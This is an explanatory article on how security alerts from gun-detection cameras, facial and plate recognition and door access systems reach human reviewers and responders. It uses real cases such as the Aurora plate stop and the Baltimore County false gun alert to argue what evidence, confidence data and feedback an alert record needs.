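# From automated security alert to human responder: evidence, confidence information and feedback

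## What happens between a detection and a response

An automated security alert is a message from a camera or door system that something may have happened and a person should check it. Schools, shops, workplaces and transport operators buy these systems because nobody can watch thousands of cameras and doors at once. Gun detection in schools is a much-debated use. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that the technology became more widely visible after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and names Omnilert, VOLT AI and ZeroEyes as the main suppliers of camera-based systems. Omnilert says more than 600 schools use its software.

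The detector is the software or sensor logic that raises the alert. The reviewer looks at the evidence and confirms or cancels the alert. The responder acts at the scene and may be a guard, a shop employee or a police officer. In a small shop, one person may be both reviewer and responder. The alert record is everything sent with the alert, including the images, time and place.

### One alert, step by step

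The first decision that affects a gun alert in a school comes long before the alert, when somebody chooses which cameras will run the detection software and where they point. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville killed one schoolmate and wounded another while Omnilert's system was running in the building. The company confirmed to Undark that he had not brandished the gun in view of any camera running the software. The system therefore produced no alert, and the people who would have reviewed one could not make up for that.

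Where a camera does have a view, the detector labels each object in the frame (a dog, a person, a possible gun) and typically gives it a confidence score, which need not be a probability. A finding becomes an alert only if its score passes a threshold that people choose in advance. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) defines the official terms for police in England and Wales who use live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. It tells forces to set the threshold to get as many true alerts as possible while keeping false ones to "an acceptable level". The police decide how many false alerts are acceptable. London's force uses a minimum of 0.64, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026).

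Who reviews the alert depends on the contract. Education Week (2025) reports that VOLT employs validators around the world who look at each flagged clip and decide whether to alert the school or the local authorities. Omnilert also supplies validators, but school officials can choose to monitor the alerts themselves. ZeroEyes runs an operations centre and says the screens there stay blank until the software identifies a gun.

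In Baltimore County, Maryland, the school system's own safety staff validate or cancel each Omnilert alert, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). If they validate it, they notify the county police, and if they cancel it, nothing more should happen. In London, an officer near the cameras compares the two images, with help from the system's operator, and decides whether to approach the person. Unlike a remote validator, the officer can question the person, who is usually still within reach.

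Alerts also reach people outside this chain of decisions. In Baltimore County, principals and other staff receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". The Baltimore Banner reported that this led to police drawing guns on a Kenwood High School student in October 2025, after reviewers had already cancelled the alert.

The responder then decides how to act on the information they have received, and someone should record what the alert turned out to be. The Metropolitan Police publish this for each deployment. On 18 March 2026, on the High Road in Wood Green, north London, the cameras produced 22 alerts. The police judged 20 of them correct and two false, and recorded ten arrests, one other outcome and 11 cases of no action. So at least nine correct matches to the watchlist led to no recorded action. A useful record should separately state whether the alert was correct and whether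 anyone needed to act on it.

### Camera findings and door events

Camera detections of a gun, an intruder, or a face or number plate on a watchlist all depend on interpreting an image, and that interpretation can be wrong.

Access-control events come from door switches and card readers and need much less interpretation. The US Department of Energy's *Door Forced Open Alarm* defines a "door forced" alert as a monitored door opening without a valid card, for instance "through the use of a key or an actual forced entry". A "door held" alert means that the door stayed open longer than expected, according to Purdue University's staff help page *What do the different Door States in ACT mean?* The Unified Facilities Guide Specifications, model contract text for US government construction, also require an alarm when the system refuses someone entry at a controlled door.

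These specifications let the operator set the delay before a "door held" alarm anywhere from one second to one minute. The delay works like a threshold on a camera score. A two-second delay causes an alert for every delivery trolley, but a one-minute delay gives a stranger plenty of time to follow an employee in before the alarm sounds.

A door alert is usually correct about the state of the door but doesn't show why the door is in that state. The Department of Energy's definition puts a caretaker with a key and a burglar with a crowbar in the same category, so the reviewer has to find out which it was. When a camera system detects a gun, the reviewer must first check whether the object in the picture is a gun.

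### Two ways to be wrong

A false alert is one that was wrong, such as a report of a gun where there was none. Security engineers use similar terms with other meanings, which makes published figures hard to compare. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handbook on protecting nuclear sites uses "nuisance alarm" for any alarm not caused by an intrusion, whether the cause was wind, wildlife or an authorised employee. It uses "false alarm" only for those generated by the equipment itself, for example through a failed component. The Department of Energy's term *False Alarm* covers alarms of unknown cause but excludes those set off by an employee who ignores procedure and opens a door without using the card reader. A supplier could therefore report few false alarms for a door even if guards are sent to it every afternoon and find no intruder.

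A missed event is a real event for which the detector raised no alert. Moving the alert threshold reduces either missed events or false alerts but increases the other. Raising it reduces false alerts, but some real guns then score too low to trigger an alert. The IAEA similarly warns that if a sensor's sensitivity is turned down to get rid of nuisance alarms, a real intruder may go unnoticed.

Missed events are also much harder to count than false alerts. A false alert leaves a record that somebody can mark as wrong, but a wanted person who walks past a camera unrecognised leaves none. The College of Policing describes estimating the detection rate by putting police staff on a test watchlist, sending them through the crowd and counting how many the system picks out. If ten walk past and the system flags nine, the detection rate is 90%.

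### Why most alerts can be false

The base rate is how often the event occurs among all the things the detector examines. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. A low base rate can greatly reduce the precision of even a very good detector, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that a school system's detector examines 100,000 objects in a week and that two of them are guns. It flags 95% of guns and 0.1% of everything else. The expected week looks like this:

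| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Other objects | about 100 | about 99,898 | 99,998 |

There are about 102 alerts, and 1.9 of them are correct. Precision is 1.9 divided by 101.9, or roughly 2%. In general, if b is the base rate, d the share of real events that the detector flags and f the share of everything else that it flags, then

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

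When two in every 100,000 objects are guns, a false alert rate of 0.1% means that about 98% of alerts are false. The rate is the percentage of harmless objects that trigger an alert, not the percentage of alerts that are false. With 99,998 harmless objects, it produces about 100 false alerts, compared with at most two true ones.

In a laboratory test with 1,000 pictures of guns and 1,000 pictures of other things, the same detector would flag 950 of the guns and one of the other things, so 99.9% of its alerts would be correct. The software is the same, but half the pictures in the test show guns. A detector can therefore do well in tests and still produce mostly false alerts in use, and a buyer who knows only the test results cannot tell how many false alerts to expect. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that gun detection algorithms work well from a scientific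 standpoint but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world. A ZeroEyes spokesperson told the magazine that the company had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, but precision cannot be estimated from that figure without the number of alerts that turned out to be neither.

Catching more guns would barely improve the precision of the detector in the example, which would still be about 2% if it caught every one. Cutting the share of harmless objects it flags from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise that to 16%. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector could flag only about one in 53,000 harmless objects.

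In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. He calculated that with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 2% of alarms would be true even if the system caught every intrusion. He expected the person on duty to stop caring when the alarm went off. He based this on studies of control rooms in power stations, mills and similar settings, and had no experiments from computer security. He also cited burglars' advice, which he traced to 1948, to tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

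Baltimore County's experience partly fits the pattern. Maryland's inspector general for education found that the school system's staff had received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% of them needed a police call, The Baltimore Banner reported. That percentage doesn't quite measure precision, because a toy pistol or a real one on a police officer's belt could set off an alert that needs no police call but isn't a software error.

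The county's detector is also probably much better than the one in the example. The school system counts over 7,000 cameras (the inspector general counted 9,500), so 100,000 objects a week would be about 14 per camera. Cameras in busy schools must examine many more objects than that, and flagging 0.1% of them would have produced far more than "thousands" of alerts in two years. Even so, guns in schools are so rare that more than 99 in 100 alerts did not warrant police.

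Street facial recognition in London shows that alerts do not have to be mostly false. At Wood Green, the cameras registered an estimated 31,360 faces, and 20 of the 22 alerts were correct by the police's own judgement, a precision of 91%. This is partly because the base rate was higher: at least one passer-by in about 1,600 was on the watchlist, against one object in 50,000 in the gun example. The false alert rate was also low, at about 0.006%. At a rate of 0.1%, the officers would have received about 31 false alerts alongside the 20 true ones. With Wood Green's false alert rate, the gun detector would reach a precision of about 23%.

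That day's results were poor by the force's standards. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* cites 12 false alerts in a year among more than three million faces. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, on the force's annual report, gives the number as ten. Eight of those involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, an imbalance the force called statistically insignificant. With a false alert rate that low, most alerts would be correct even in the gun example. No comparable figures are public for gun detection in schools.

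### Checking as part of the design

When most alerts are false, a system that sends each one straight to armed police is dangerous, however well the software performs. The system has to include a check by an operator from the start. The IAEA counts an alarm as a detection only if the operator assesses it correctly, so it calculates the probability of detection by multiplying the probability that a sensor picks up the intruder by the probability that the operator assesses the alarm correctly.

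The same multiplication shows that checking alerts removes most false ones but also loses some real guns. Suppose, again for illustration, that the reviewer confirms 90% of the real guns and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alerts. Of the week's 102 alerts, 1.7 real ones and two false ones now reach the responder, so nearly half of the alerts the responder receives are real, compared with 2% before the check. But the share of guns that lead to a response drops from 95% to about 86%, because the reviewer dismisses some of them. A careless reviewer could lower that share much further, and a reviewer with a blurred picture might do no better than a careless one.

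Baltimore County's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, defended the detector on these lines after the Kenwood alert. "The program did what it was supposed to do," she said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*, which was to raise an alert "for humans to take a look". She has a point about the arithmetic, since any detector of rare events will produce false alerts. But her defence works only if the reviewer's decision determines what happens next. Much therefore depends on what the reviewer sees in the minute or less before deciding, and on what the responder is told, including when the decision is that they should stay away. It also depends on whether anyone uses the hundred false alerts to shorten next week's list.

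## What evidence a camera alert should carry

Detection software in schools has mistaken a clarinet and a bag of chips for guns, according to Undark. Most people can tell a clarinet from a rifle with a decent view, but whether a reviewer has that view depends on what the alert record contains.

### Full frame, crop and marked object

Many systems send a crop, a small picture cut out around the object. It shows detail but removes the surroundings that would indicate the object's size, so a pocket torch and a rifle can appear the same size on the screen.

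The full frame lets the reviewer compare the object with things of known size. Suppose a two-metre door next to the person is 400 pixels tall. Each pixel then covers 5 mm, so an object 40 pixels long is about 20 cm, which fits a pistol but is too short for a rifle. The full frame also shows the setting, such as a band rehearsal or a corridor full of running students.

Sending only the full frame causes a different mistake. An object 40 pixels long takes up about 2% of the width of a high-definition frame. The reviewer may look at an umbrella, decide it's harmless and cancel the alert without noticing the pistol two metres away. A thin box around the object prevents this. A sample message in *Message Broker 0.29.2*, a developer guide from the camera maker Axis Communications, contains a crop 30% wider and taller than the box around the object, a yellow bus. The message also gives the crop's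 position, so the receiving software can show where in the frame it came from.

### What a still picture hides

Size wouldn't distinguish the clarinet from a short rifle, because both are about 65 cm long. A few seconds of video might, because the student may put the instrument to their lips. Video could also help with a dark phone held at arm's length, which can look like a pistol until its owner turns it round and taps the screen.

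Footage from the seconds before the detection shows where the object came from. For example, a man who took the object out of a toolbox is probably holding a drill. The system has to keep recent footage in memory all the time to include these seconds in an alert, because nobody knows which seconds matter until the detector finds something.

Footage of the seconds afterwards is harder to provide because the system has to wait for it. Waiting ten seconds to complete a clip delays every response by ten seconds. According to Undark, the whole process, from capturing the image to sending officers, supposedly takes less than five seconds. A reviewer working at that speed can see a still and perhaps a moment of video. In the Antioch High School shooting, the gunman fired ten shots within 17 seconds, so the shooting would have ended before a reviewer could finish watching a 20-second clip and make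 a decision.

The system should therefore send the still and the preceding seconds of footage immediately, then add later footage while the reviewer is looking. A reviewer who recognises a gun in the still can confirm the alert without waiting for the later footage.

Total viewing time is small: staff in the hypothetical school system, with 102 alerts a week, would need 34 minutes a week to watch 20 seconds of each. The delay in responding to a rare real alert matters more, and a cluttered screen adds to it. The first screen should show only the marked frame, the crop, a looping clip and the location, with everything else one click away.

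A live view shows the reviewer whether the scene has changed since the alert. It can also mislead, since an empty corridor may only mean that the person has walked round the corner. ZeroEyes told Undark that its reviewers see no live feed from any camera. This keeps strangers from watching students all day, but the reviewers can't follow a person who leaves the picture unless the software detects the gun again.

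### Place, time and the exact claim

A police officer arriving at a school for the first time won't know where "Camera 14" is. A map tells them where to go if it also shows which way the camera points. A camera on the gym wall may be watching a gate 80 metres away, and without its direction the officer would go to the gym.

The record needs both the time the camera captured the image and the time the alert arrived. If only the arrival time appears, people will treat an old picture as current. At a normal walking speed of about 1.4 metres a second, someone could walk 56 metres in the 40 seconds after a picture was taken. The clocks also have to agree, because a camera clock that is two minutes slow makes a new image look two minutes old.

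The alert's wording matters too. A gun detector finds an object that looks like a gun, possibly in someone's hand. An alert headed "armed intruder" also implies that the gun is real and that the person doesn't belong there, but the software has checked neither. An officer who reads it may take both as fact.

An alert should include a note on image quality so that a reviewer doesn't cancel it for showing no gun when the picture is too dark to show one. The reviewer should be able to answer "can't tell". IPVM's *Video Alarm Verification Guide*, an older trade guide to checking burglar alarms by video, describes motion sensors with built-in cameras that send short clips, typically black and white and low-resolution. According to the guide, these clips are usually unsuitable for identifying people. For example, a clip can show that somebody is in a warehouse but not whether that person is the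 manager.

The detector's version and threshold help little in the first minute, but they keep people from relying on outdated experience. A reviewer who remembers that the old software flagged every umbrella may dismiss an alert from a new version that no longer makes that mistake. Anyone who investigates the alert later will also need to know which software produced it.

Recent alerts from the same camera can reveal a recurring cause, such as a coat stand that has triggered it ten times in one morning. They help only if the record shows where in the picture each alert arose and what it turned out to be. A count alone can mislead, because one reviewer will read ten alerts as ten confirmations and another as proof that the camera is unreliable.

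### Face alerts

The reviewer of a face alert needs to see the live picture and the enrolled (watchlist) picture side by side, at a similar size. With only the live image and a name, the reviewer can confirm that someone walked past but not that it was the person named.

The age of the enrolled picture affects how much a difference between the two faces means. A fuller face in the camera image means little if the enrolled picture is ten years old and shows a 16-year-old, but it counts against the match if the picture is from last week.

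The source of the enrolled picture matters because the picture may show the wrong person. A custody photograph usually shows someone whose identity police have checked, from the front and in good light. A shop may instead enrol a frame from a ceiling camera after an employee decides which customer stole something. If the employee chose the wrong customer, the software can correctly match that customer on their next visit, and comparing the two faces will not reveal the error.

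Responders need to know why a person was put on the watchlist to decide how to act on a correct match. In Wood Green, at least nine correct matches led to no recorded action. A missing child, a customer whose ban ended last month and a man wanted for a violent crime could all appear as "watchlist match", and a guard who sees only that label may treat the child as a suspect.

### Plate alerts and the Aurora stop

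A camera alert can be wrong even when every character on the number plate matches, as happened in Aurora, Colorado. Plates still seem easier to compare than faces, because each character either matches or doesn't.

On 2 August 2020, a plate reader at a junction sent a stolen-vehicle alert to a patrol car. According to the officers' accounts in Aurora Police Department's *General Offense Hardcopy* (2021), one officer recognised the alert because the same car had triggered it several times in July. He kept the alert's photograph on his screen while he and a colleague searched a nearby car park, where they found a blue Dodge Journey whose plate matched the one in the photograph.

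This check could show only that the officers had found the car the camera had photographed. The photograph contained no evidence that the car was stolen. A sergeant listening to the radio heard the officers ask the dispatcher which was stolen, the plate or the vehicle. The dispatcher replied "the vehicle", but the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle in Montana.

The officers drew their guns and ordered Brittney Gilliam and four girls out of the car. Wyoming Public Media's *No Charges For Colorado Officers Who Held Black Children At Gunpoint* gives the girls' ages as 6 to 17. Only after the stop had begun did the dispatcher describe the stolen vehicle. Side by side, the two descriptions make the error obvious:

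| | Photographed by the camera | Stolen-vehicle record |
|---|---|---|
| Plate number | Same | Same |
| Issuing state | Colorado | Montana |
| Vehicle | Blue Dodge Journey | Yellow motorcycle |

PBS's *Family of Black girls handcuffed, held at gunpoint by Colorado police* reports that officers kept their guns drawn for about three and a half minutes and that the family reached a $1.9 million settlement. Denver7's *No charges for Aurora officers who handcuffed Black family*, drawing on the prosecutors' review, puts the time in handcuffs at about eight and a half minutes. The correct information came too late to stop the response; Denver7 reports that an officer handcuffed two of the girls after the dispatcher had mentioned the motorcycle.

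The prosecutors concluded that the officer "had no reasonable way to know" of the error when he began the stop. Wyoming Public Media quotes a newspaper's view that the officers failed to check the car against the stolen vehicle's description. Both views have some merit. The officers did check the car, but not against the right description, which the dispatcher could have given them if they had asked. An alert that showed "Montana, motorcycle" next to the photograph would probably have prevented the stop without anyone having to ask.

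Afterwards, the police chief defended the officers by saying that "they have a picture of the vehicle". A Gizmodo article in the AI Incident Database objected that the picture should then have shown a motorcycle. But a plate reader photographs passing traffic, so its picture could only show the Dodge. Reviewers need labels that distinguish what the camera photographed from what is in the stolen-vehicle record.

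Two other details made the alert more convincing than it should have been. The July hits looked like repeated confirmation, although the system was probably matching the same number to the same record each time. The Dodge had also been stolen that February and recovered three days later, according to the Aurora Police Department. Gilliam mentioned that theft during the stop, which gave a plausible but wrong explanation for the alert. The date and vehicle on the stolen record would have distinguished the two thefts. The officer's report called the alert a "misread", but the camera had read the number correctly.

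### Plate errors since Aurora

An incorrect plate number in a stolen-plate record led to a police stop in Plymouth, Minnesota, at the end of June 2026. CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen, lead to police stop* (2026) reports that plate readers made by Flock, a US camera company, twice flagged a Range Rover that the motoring journalist Joel Feder was test-driving. The car's New Jersey manufacturer plate read "34 10 DTM", with the "10" in smaller characters. A plate reported stolen in California a few days earlier was entered in the national crime database as "34 DTM".

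Police ran the vehicle identification number and found that the car was legitimate, according to IBTimes UK's *AI License Plate System Wrongly Tracks Journalist Before Police Surround Range Rover*. They then turned to the plate, because the theft report was for a plate, not a car. An alert showing the photographed plate above the exact text of the record would have given officers a chance to notice the missing digits before they surrounded the car. Flock told CBS News that police should not stop a car based on an alert alone. That advice is sensible, but it is easier to follow if the alert contains something officers can investigate.

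Vehicle type alone is sometimes too coarse to expose a mistaken match. The Police Funding Database describes a stop in North Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, in May 2024, after a plate reader identified a teenager's Dodge Charger as a stolen Dodge Challenger. Both are Dodge cars, so an alert would need to include the model to show the difference.

Some vehicle alerts involve no plate match. In Lexington, Kentucky, the victim of a road-rage incident described a dark Ram 2500 pickup without giving a plate number. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras Lead Police To Identify Wrong Car In Road Rage Case* (2026) reports that police found a similar truck through Flock's cameras and showed the victim its picture. The victim was "very confident" that it was the right truck, and armed officers went to the home of the couple who owned it at about four in the morning. Police believed the couple's account and told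 them they weren't in trouble.

The camera image could support only the claim "a dark truck of the same model". A witness shown a picture of one such truck has little opportunity to pick out a different one. The time and place of the image could have provided a separate test, and Jalopnik asks whether the attacker could have driven from the scene to the camera in the time available.

### What ONVIF metadata can carry

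The industry body ONVIF publishes common formats that let cameras and security software from different makers work together. Its *Analytics Service Specification* (2026) covers metadata, the structured description a camera sends alongside its video. An integrator, the firm that connects the cameras to the reviewer's screen, can build much of an alert record from this metadata.

Every described frame must have a capture time precise enough to identify one frame of video, so the software can find the matching clip. An object can have a box, a geographic position and a list of classes, each with a likelihood between 0 and 1. One example labels an object a vehicle at 0.8, a car at 0.75 and a truck at 0.3. These don't add up to 1 because the labels overlap. If the screen shows only the first label, the responder can't see that the others are less certain. For people, the format has fields for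 a weapon's category and pose.

The standard makes pictures optional, both of the whole scene and of the object. If the installer leaves the image setting for face or plate recognition empty, the camera must leave out the picture. An alert can therefore meet the standard without giving the reviewer a picture. *Basic types*, which describes Axis Communications' own format, requires a box for each detected object but makes the class optional, so a valid message could locate an object without identifying it.

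For plates, ONVIF provides fields for the country, the issuing state, and the vehicle's type, brand and model. These fields could hold every detail that differed in the Aurora and North Myrtle Beach cases. But they describe only the vehicle the camera saw, so the integrator has to fetch the police record and show it alongside. ONVIF treats a missing likelihood in these fields as 100%, so a screen may show "Colorado, 100%" only because the camera supplied no figure.

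A face alert must include an enrolment number. A link to the enrolled picture is optional, and no listed field covers the picture's age, its source or the reason for enrolment. The standard labels for the matching list are "Whitelisted", "Blacklisted" and "Temporary", so a guard could not tell from the label that the person is a missing child.

A camera can warn that its picture is too dark, too bright or too blurry, but it sends this warning separately, and the integrator has to connect it to a gun alert from the same camera. An integrator can also confuse two scales. Likelihoods run from 0 to 1, while the specification's sample settings for minimum confidence run from 0 to 100. Entering 0.8 for the minimum, meaning 80%, would let almost everything through.

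In December 2025, ONVIF added summaries that cover an object for as long as it stays in view. If a camera has sent an early summary, it must also send a final one, even if the object no longer meets the criteria that triggered the first. A camera that mistook a distant umbrella for a rifle could correct the error when the person came closer, if the integrator delivers the final summary to whoever received the early one.

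A reviewer may not see every field that a camera sends. Milestone Systems' *Metadata Search integration*, a guide to connecting cameras to the company's video software, lists ONVIF elements that the software's search function doesn't use. Buyers should therefore ask to see an actual alert on the reviewer's screen, because they can't tell what will appear there from a claim that the camera supports ONVIF. The integrator also has to add the arrival time, the map and the outcomes of earlier alerts.

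### A sample record for a suspected gun

A completed record for an alert at an invented school might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Object resembling a long gun in one person's right hand |
| Place | Hillside High School, ground floor, corridor outside the music room; camera 14, facing east; map attached |
| Captured | 7 October 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Received | 10:42:10, three seconds later |
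| Still pictures | Full frame with the object marked; crop of the object and both hands |
| Video | 10:41:57 to 10:42:07 attached; next ten seconds to follow; live view available |
| Estimated size | 130 pixels, about 65 cm, measured against the door beside the person |
| Image quality | Good light; slight blur around the hands |
| Confidence score | 0.83, with a threshold of 0.80; not a probability |
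| Detector | Version 4.2, installed 28 September |
| Recent alerts from this camera | 1 October, version 4.2: clarinet, false alert. 24 September, version 4.1: music stand, false alert |
| Status | Awaiting review; police not notified |

The reviewer should watch the clip before cancelling the alert, even though the music room and the alert of 1 October make another clarinet the obvious guess. Someone carrying a rifle could also walk past a music room.

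## What evidence a door or entrance alert should carry

A door alert starts with a switch instead of a picture. The switch shows that the door opened, and software uses other signals to work out whether anyone was entitled to open it. A reviewer who sees only the result, such as "door forced", can't check how the software reached it.

### How the system infers an event

The door contact is usually a magnet and a switch that show whether the door is open or closed. Some doors also have a sensor that shows whether the lock's bolt is in place. A reader on the outside checks cards, codes or fingerprints. An exit sensor on the inside, either a motion detector or a switch in the handle, detects someone about to leave. A small computer called the controller combines these signals.

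The US patent *Security access control system and method for making same* (Graichen, 2012) describes the basic logic for a forced door. When the door contact opens, the controller checks whether it has just received a valid credential or an exit request. If it has received neither, it reports "door forced". If the opening was allowed, a timer starts, and the controller reports "door held" if the contact is still open when the timer expires.

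"Door forced" therefore means that two signals were missing. IPVM's *How Do You Handle 'Forced Door' Alarms?* (2013), a discussion among installers, points out that the alert does not measure force. Purdue University's definition includes the exit request. If the system ignored exit requests, everyone who left without using a card would cause an alert.

The schedule matters too, because during opening hours the door may be unlocked and people can walk in without a credential. The controller must then accept openings that it would report as forced at midnight.

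### Why doors report force when nobody used any

Many false "forced" alerts come from people leaving normally. In *Stop Nuisance Alarms!*, Jensen (2010), who managed security at a Minnesota university, describes the "lingering goodbye". Someone stands almost still at the door while talking, and the motion detector above them stops sensing movement. When they leave, the door opens before the detector senses them again, so the system reports it as forced.

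A switch in the handle can fail in a similar way. The help page *Why do I see reports of "FORCED DOOR" in my NDE audits?*, from the lock maker Allegion, explains that the lock discards the exit request if someone holds the handle down for several seconds. The log then shows an exit request followed a few seconds later by a forced door.

Two people leaving in quick succession can cause the same alert. A motion detector sends one signal and then, according to Graichen, sends nothing more until it resets a few seconds later. If the door closes behind the first person and the second opens it before the reset, the controller receives no new exit request.

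Sometimes the exit signal is late. Schneider Electric's *Delaying a Forced Entry Alarm* (2018) describes a motion sensor that is too slow to report an exit before the door opens. A contributor to the IPVM discussion says the gap is only milliseconds on some magnetic locks. A log that records only whole seconds can't show which signal came first.

Faulty equipment leaves other patterns in the log. If the exit switch is broken, the log contains no exit requests, and every departure looks like a break-in. If the latch doesn't catch in the frame, people can push the door open without a card. Allegion found students doing this at one site, where the log showed many forced doors and hardly any card reads. A misaligned door contact can produce contradictory signals, and the patent application *False Alarm Detection and Diagnostics* identifies this fault from a "door ok" and a "door forced" signal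 at the same moment.

A loose door can trigger a forced-door alert without anyone opening it. Graichen gives the examples of ventilation pressure and heavy traffic outside, either of which can move the door just far enough to break the contact. The patent's remedy is to report a very short opening as a "loose door" instead. But if the time limit is too long, an intruder who slips in quickly is also reported as a loose door. A more cautious version therefore still reports a forced door if a sensor detects movement inside.

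Exit sensors can also hide a real intrusion. Schneider Electric's *Forced Door and Door Open Too Long Alarms not Showing up* (2018) attributes some missing alerts to an exit sensor that triggers when nobody is leaving, which makes the controller treat a forced door as a valid opening. Genetec's *Troubleshooting* guide covers logs with far more exit requests than the door's use would explain. An installer who makes the sensor more sensitive to stop false alerts may create this problem, and nobody will complain because the alerts have stopped.

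### Why doors report being held open

A "door held" alert can correctly report a harmless event. Purdue University lists deliveries, objects in the doorway and heavy foot traffic among the causes. If the timer is set to 30 seconds and someone walks through every three seconds, the door may never close long enough to reset the timer.

A slow or weak closer (the arm that pulls the door shut) causes the alert at quieter times. The reviewer can recognise this fault because the door closes by itself, a few seconds late, after one person has gone through. With a misaligned contact, the log may record the door as open for hours while the video shows it closed.

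A wrong schedule can cause either kind of alert. Suppose a shop opens an hour early on Saturday, but the controller still has the weekday hours. An employee who unlocks the door with a key triggers a "forced" alert, and one who props it open for customers triggers a "held" alert. A mistake in the holiday schedule can be more serious, because if the controller unlocks the door on a day when the building is empty, a stranger can walk in without triggering an alert.

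### What lets a reviewer tell the difference

The most useful evidence is the sequence of signals from that door, including those from the minute before the alert. It should show card reads (including refused cards), exit requests, signals from the door contact and bolt, and any tampering, with times to a fraction of a second. A refused card followed by a forced door could mean an employee whose pass has expired or a stranger trying a card they found.

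The *User Guide on Automatic Access Control Systems* (2024), from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), says the display should show relevant information and help the operator decide on a response, but it doesn't list what to show for a forced door. In its example of user permissions, guards can reset alarms and view alarm logs, but only supervisors and administrators can view the event logs. A guard with these permissions could cancel a "forced" alert without being able to see that a missing exit request caused it. Attaching a minute of that door's events to the alert would solve this without giving every guard access to everyone's movements.

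If someone used a card, the reviewer needs the cardholder's name and photograph to compare with the video, because the log can show only whose card was used. The record should also show whether the door was meant to be locked at that time, including any holiday or temporary change to the schedule.

The door's history should give the time and cause of earlier alerts. Siemens offers a dashboard that counts forced and held alarms at each door by day and hour, which would reveal a cluster at closing time. But 40 forced alerts could mean a faulty latch or 40 people using the wrong exit. A record of unfinished maintenance jobs helps responders tell which is more likely. A broken lock is also a good reason to take an alert seriously, because anyone can push the door open.

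Events elsewhere in the building can also explain an alert. ProtectUK, the British police's security guidance, notes that doors may unlock automatically when a fire alarm sounds. If twenty doors then open within a few seconds, people are probably evacuating, though an intruder could use the evacuation as cover.

### Linking the door to the right video

The video has to start before the door opens. For a "door held" alert, it has to go back further than the length of the timer. With a 60-second timer, if the clip starts only ten seconds before the alert, the door is already open and the reviewer can't see who opened it.

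According to IPVM's video verification guide, software in monitoring centres usually attaches the clip automatically. Someone must first link each door to the camera that covers it. *What the New SIA + ALERRT Research on Doors Means for Every*, from a supplier of video software, lists wrong links and badly aimed cameras among the possible faults. A reviewer who receives a clip of the wrong door may see a quiet corridor and cancel a real alert.

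A difference between the two systems' clocks can cause the same mistake. Suppose the door controller's clock is right and the camera's is 30 seconds slow. The door opens at 10:14:05, and the software asks for the footage marked 10:13:55 to 10:14:15. Because the camera's clock is slow, that clip shows 10:14:25 to 10:14:45, after the person has gone.

If the camera's clock is 30 seconds fast, the clip shows 10:13:25 to 10:13:45. An employee who left through the door at 10:13:35 would seem to have caused the alert. This is worse than an empty picture because the reviewer could easily believe the wrong explanation.

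Both systems should use the same time source. A simple test is to open each door in view of its camera and check that the picture and the log agree. NPSA recommends testing the integrated system as a whole, with the control room confirming what it receives. It also warns that a successful test of one door doesn't prove that the others work, and calls for another test after any repair or adjustment.

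### One "door forced" alert, reviewed twice

In a hypothetical office, a guard needs six minutes to reach the rear stairs. The reviewer receives only "Door 7 forced, 18:42:10".

They can send the guard or guess. If the guard goes, he or she will arrive at 18:48 and find a closed door and empty stairs. The guard would find the same thing whether an employee had gone home or an intruder had entered and moved on. The visit takes at least 12 minutes of walking and may not show which happened.

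Now suppose the alert includes these events:

| Time | Event at door 7 |
|---|---|
| 18:00:00.0 | Door locks on schedule |
| 18:41:52.0 | Exit sensor detects movement inside; a five-second exit period starts |
| 18:41:57.0 | Exit period ends |
| 18:42:10.2 | Door opens; controller reports "door forced" |
| 18:42:10.6 | Exit sensor detects movement inside |
| 18:42:14.1 | Door closes; bolt in place |

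This looks like people lingering at the door to say goodbye. The door had nine forced-door alerts in 30 days, eight of them between 17:30 and 19:00, which fits that explanation. A maintenance job to re-aim the exit sensor is also open.

None of this proves what happened at 18:42, because the log would look the same if someone with a stolen key had opened the door from outside shortly after an employee walked past the sensor. The reviewer therefore watches the video from 18:41:40. It shows two employees talking inside the door, then one of them leaving, and nobody coming in. The reviewer cancels the alert and records a slow exit as the cause.

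If the video instead showed a man waiting outside catch the door as the employee left and walk in, the reviewer should send the guard with the man's picture and the direction he took. Every entry in the table could still be the same, so a reviewer who relied on the door's history would have cancelled this alert too.

### Tailgating and shared cards

The man at door 7 was tailgating, which means following someone through a door without using your own credential. He triggered an alert only because the exit sensor had failed to register the employee. On a normal entry, the log shows one valid card and a door that opens and closes on time, no matter how many people walk through.

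Detecting tailgating requires a device that counts people, such as a camera with suitable software or a turnstile that admits one person at a time. An alert should show how many people went through, how many valid cards the reader accepted, and a clip with everyone visible. The reviewer then has to find out whether the extra person was entitled to enter. If a colleague held the door for them, a later card read at an inner door may show who they are.

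An anti-passback rule stops someone from passing their card back for another person to use. Once a card has been used to enter, it can't be used to enter again until the system has recorded its holder leaving. The rule doesn't stop two people from entering together, so NPSA advises combining it with anti-tailgating measures, which don't prevent card sharing on their own.

Tailgating can also cause false anti-passback alerts. If an employee follows a colleague out to lunch without using a card, the system still records them as inside and refuses them entry when they return. An evacuation could cause the same problem for everyone in a building, and NPSA tells sites to plan how they will reset anti-passback afterwards. The alert should therefore show the earlier entry, the missing exit and the cardholder's photograph. *NSF 271.3 Marking Table for NCP 109 Issue 4 Access Control Systems* (2024),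 which the UK inspection body NSI uses to mark faults, includes badly configured anti-passback that lets people re-enter without leaving.

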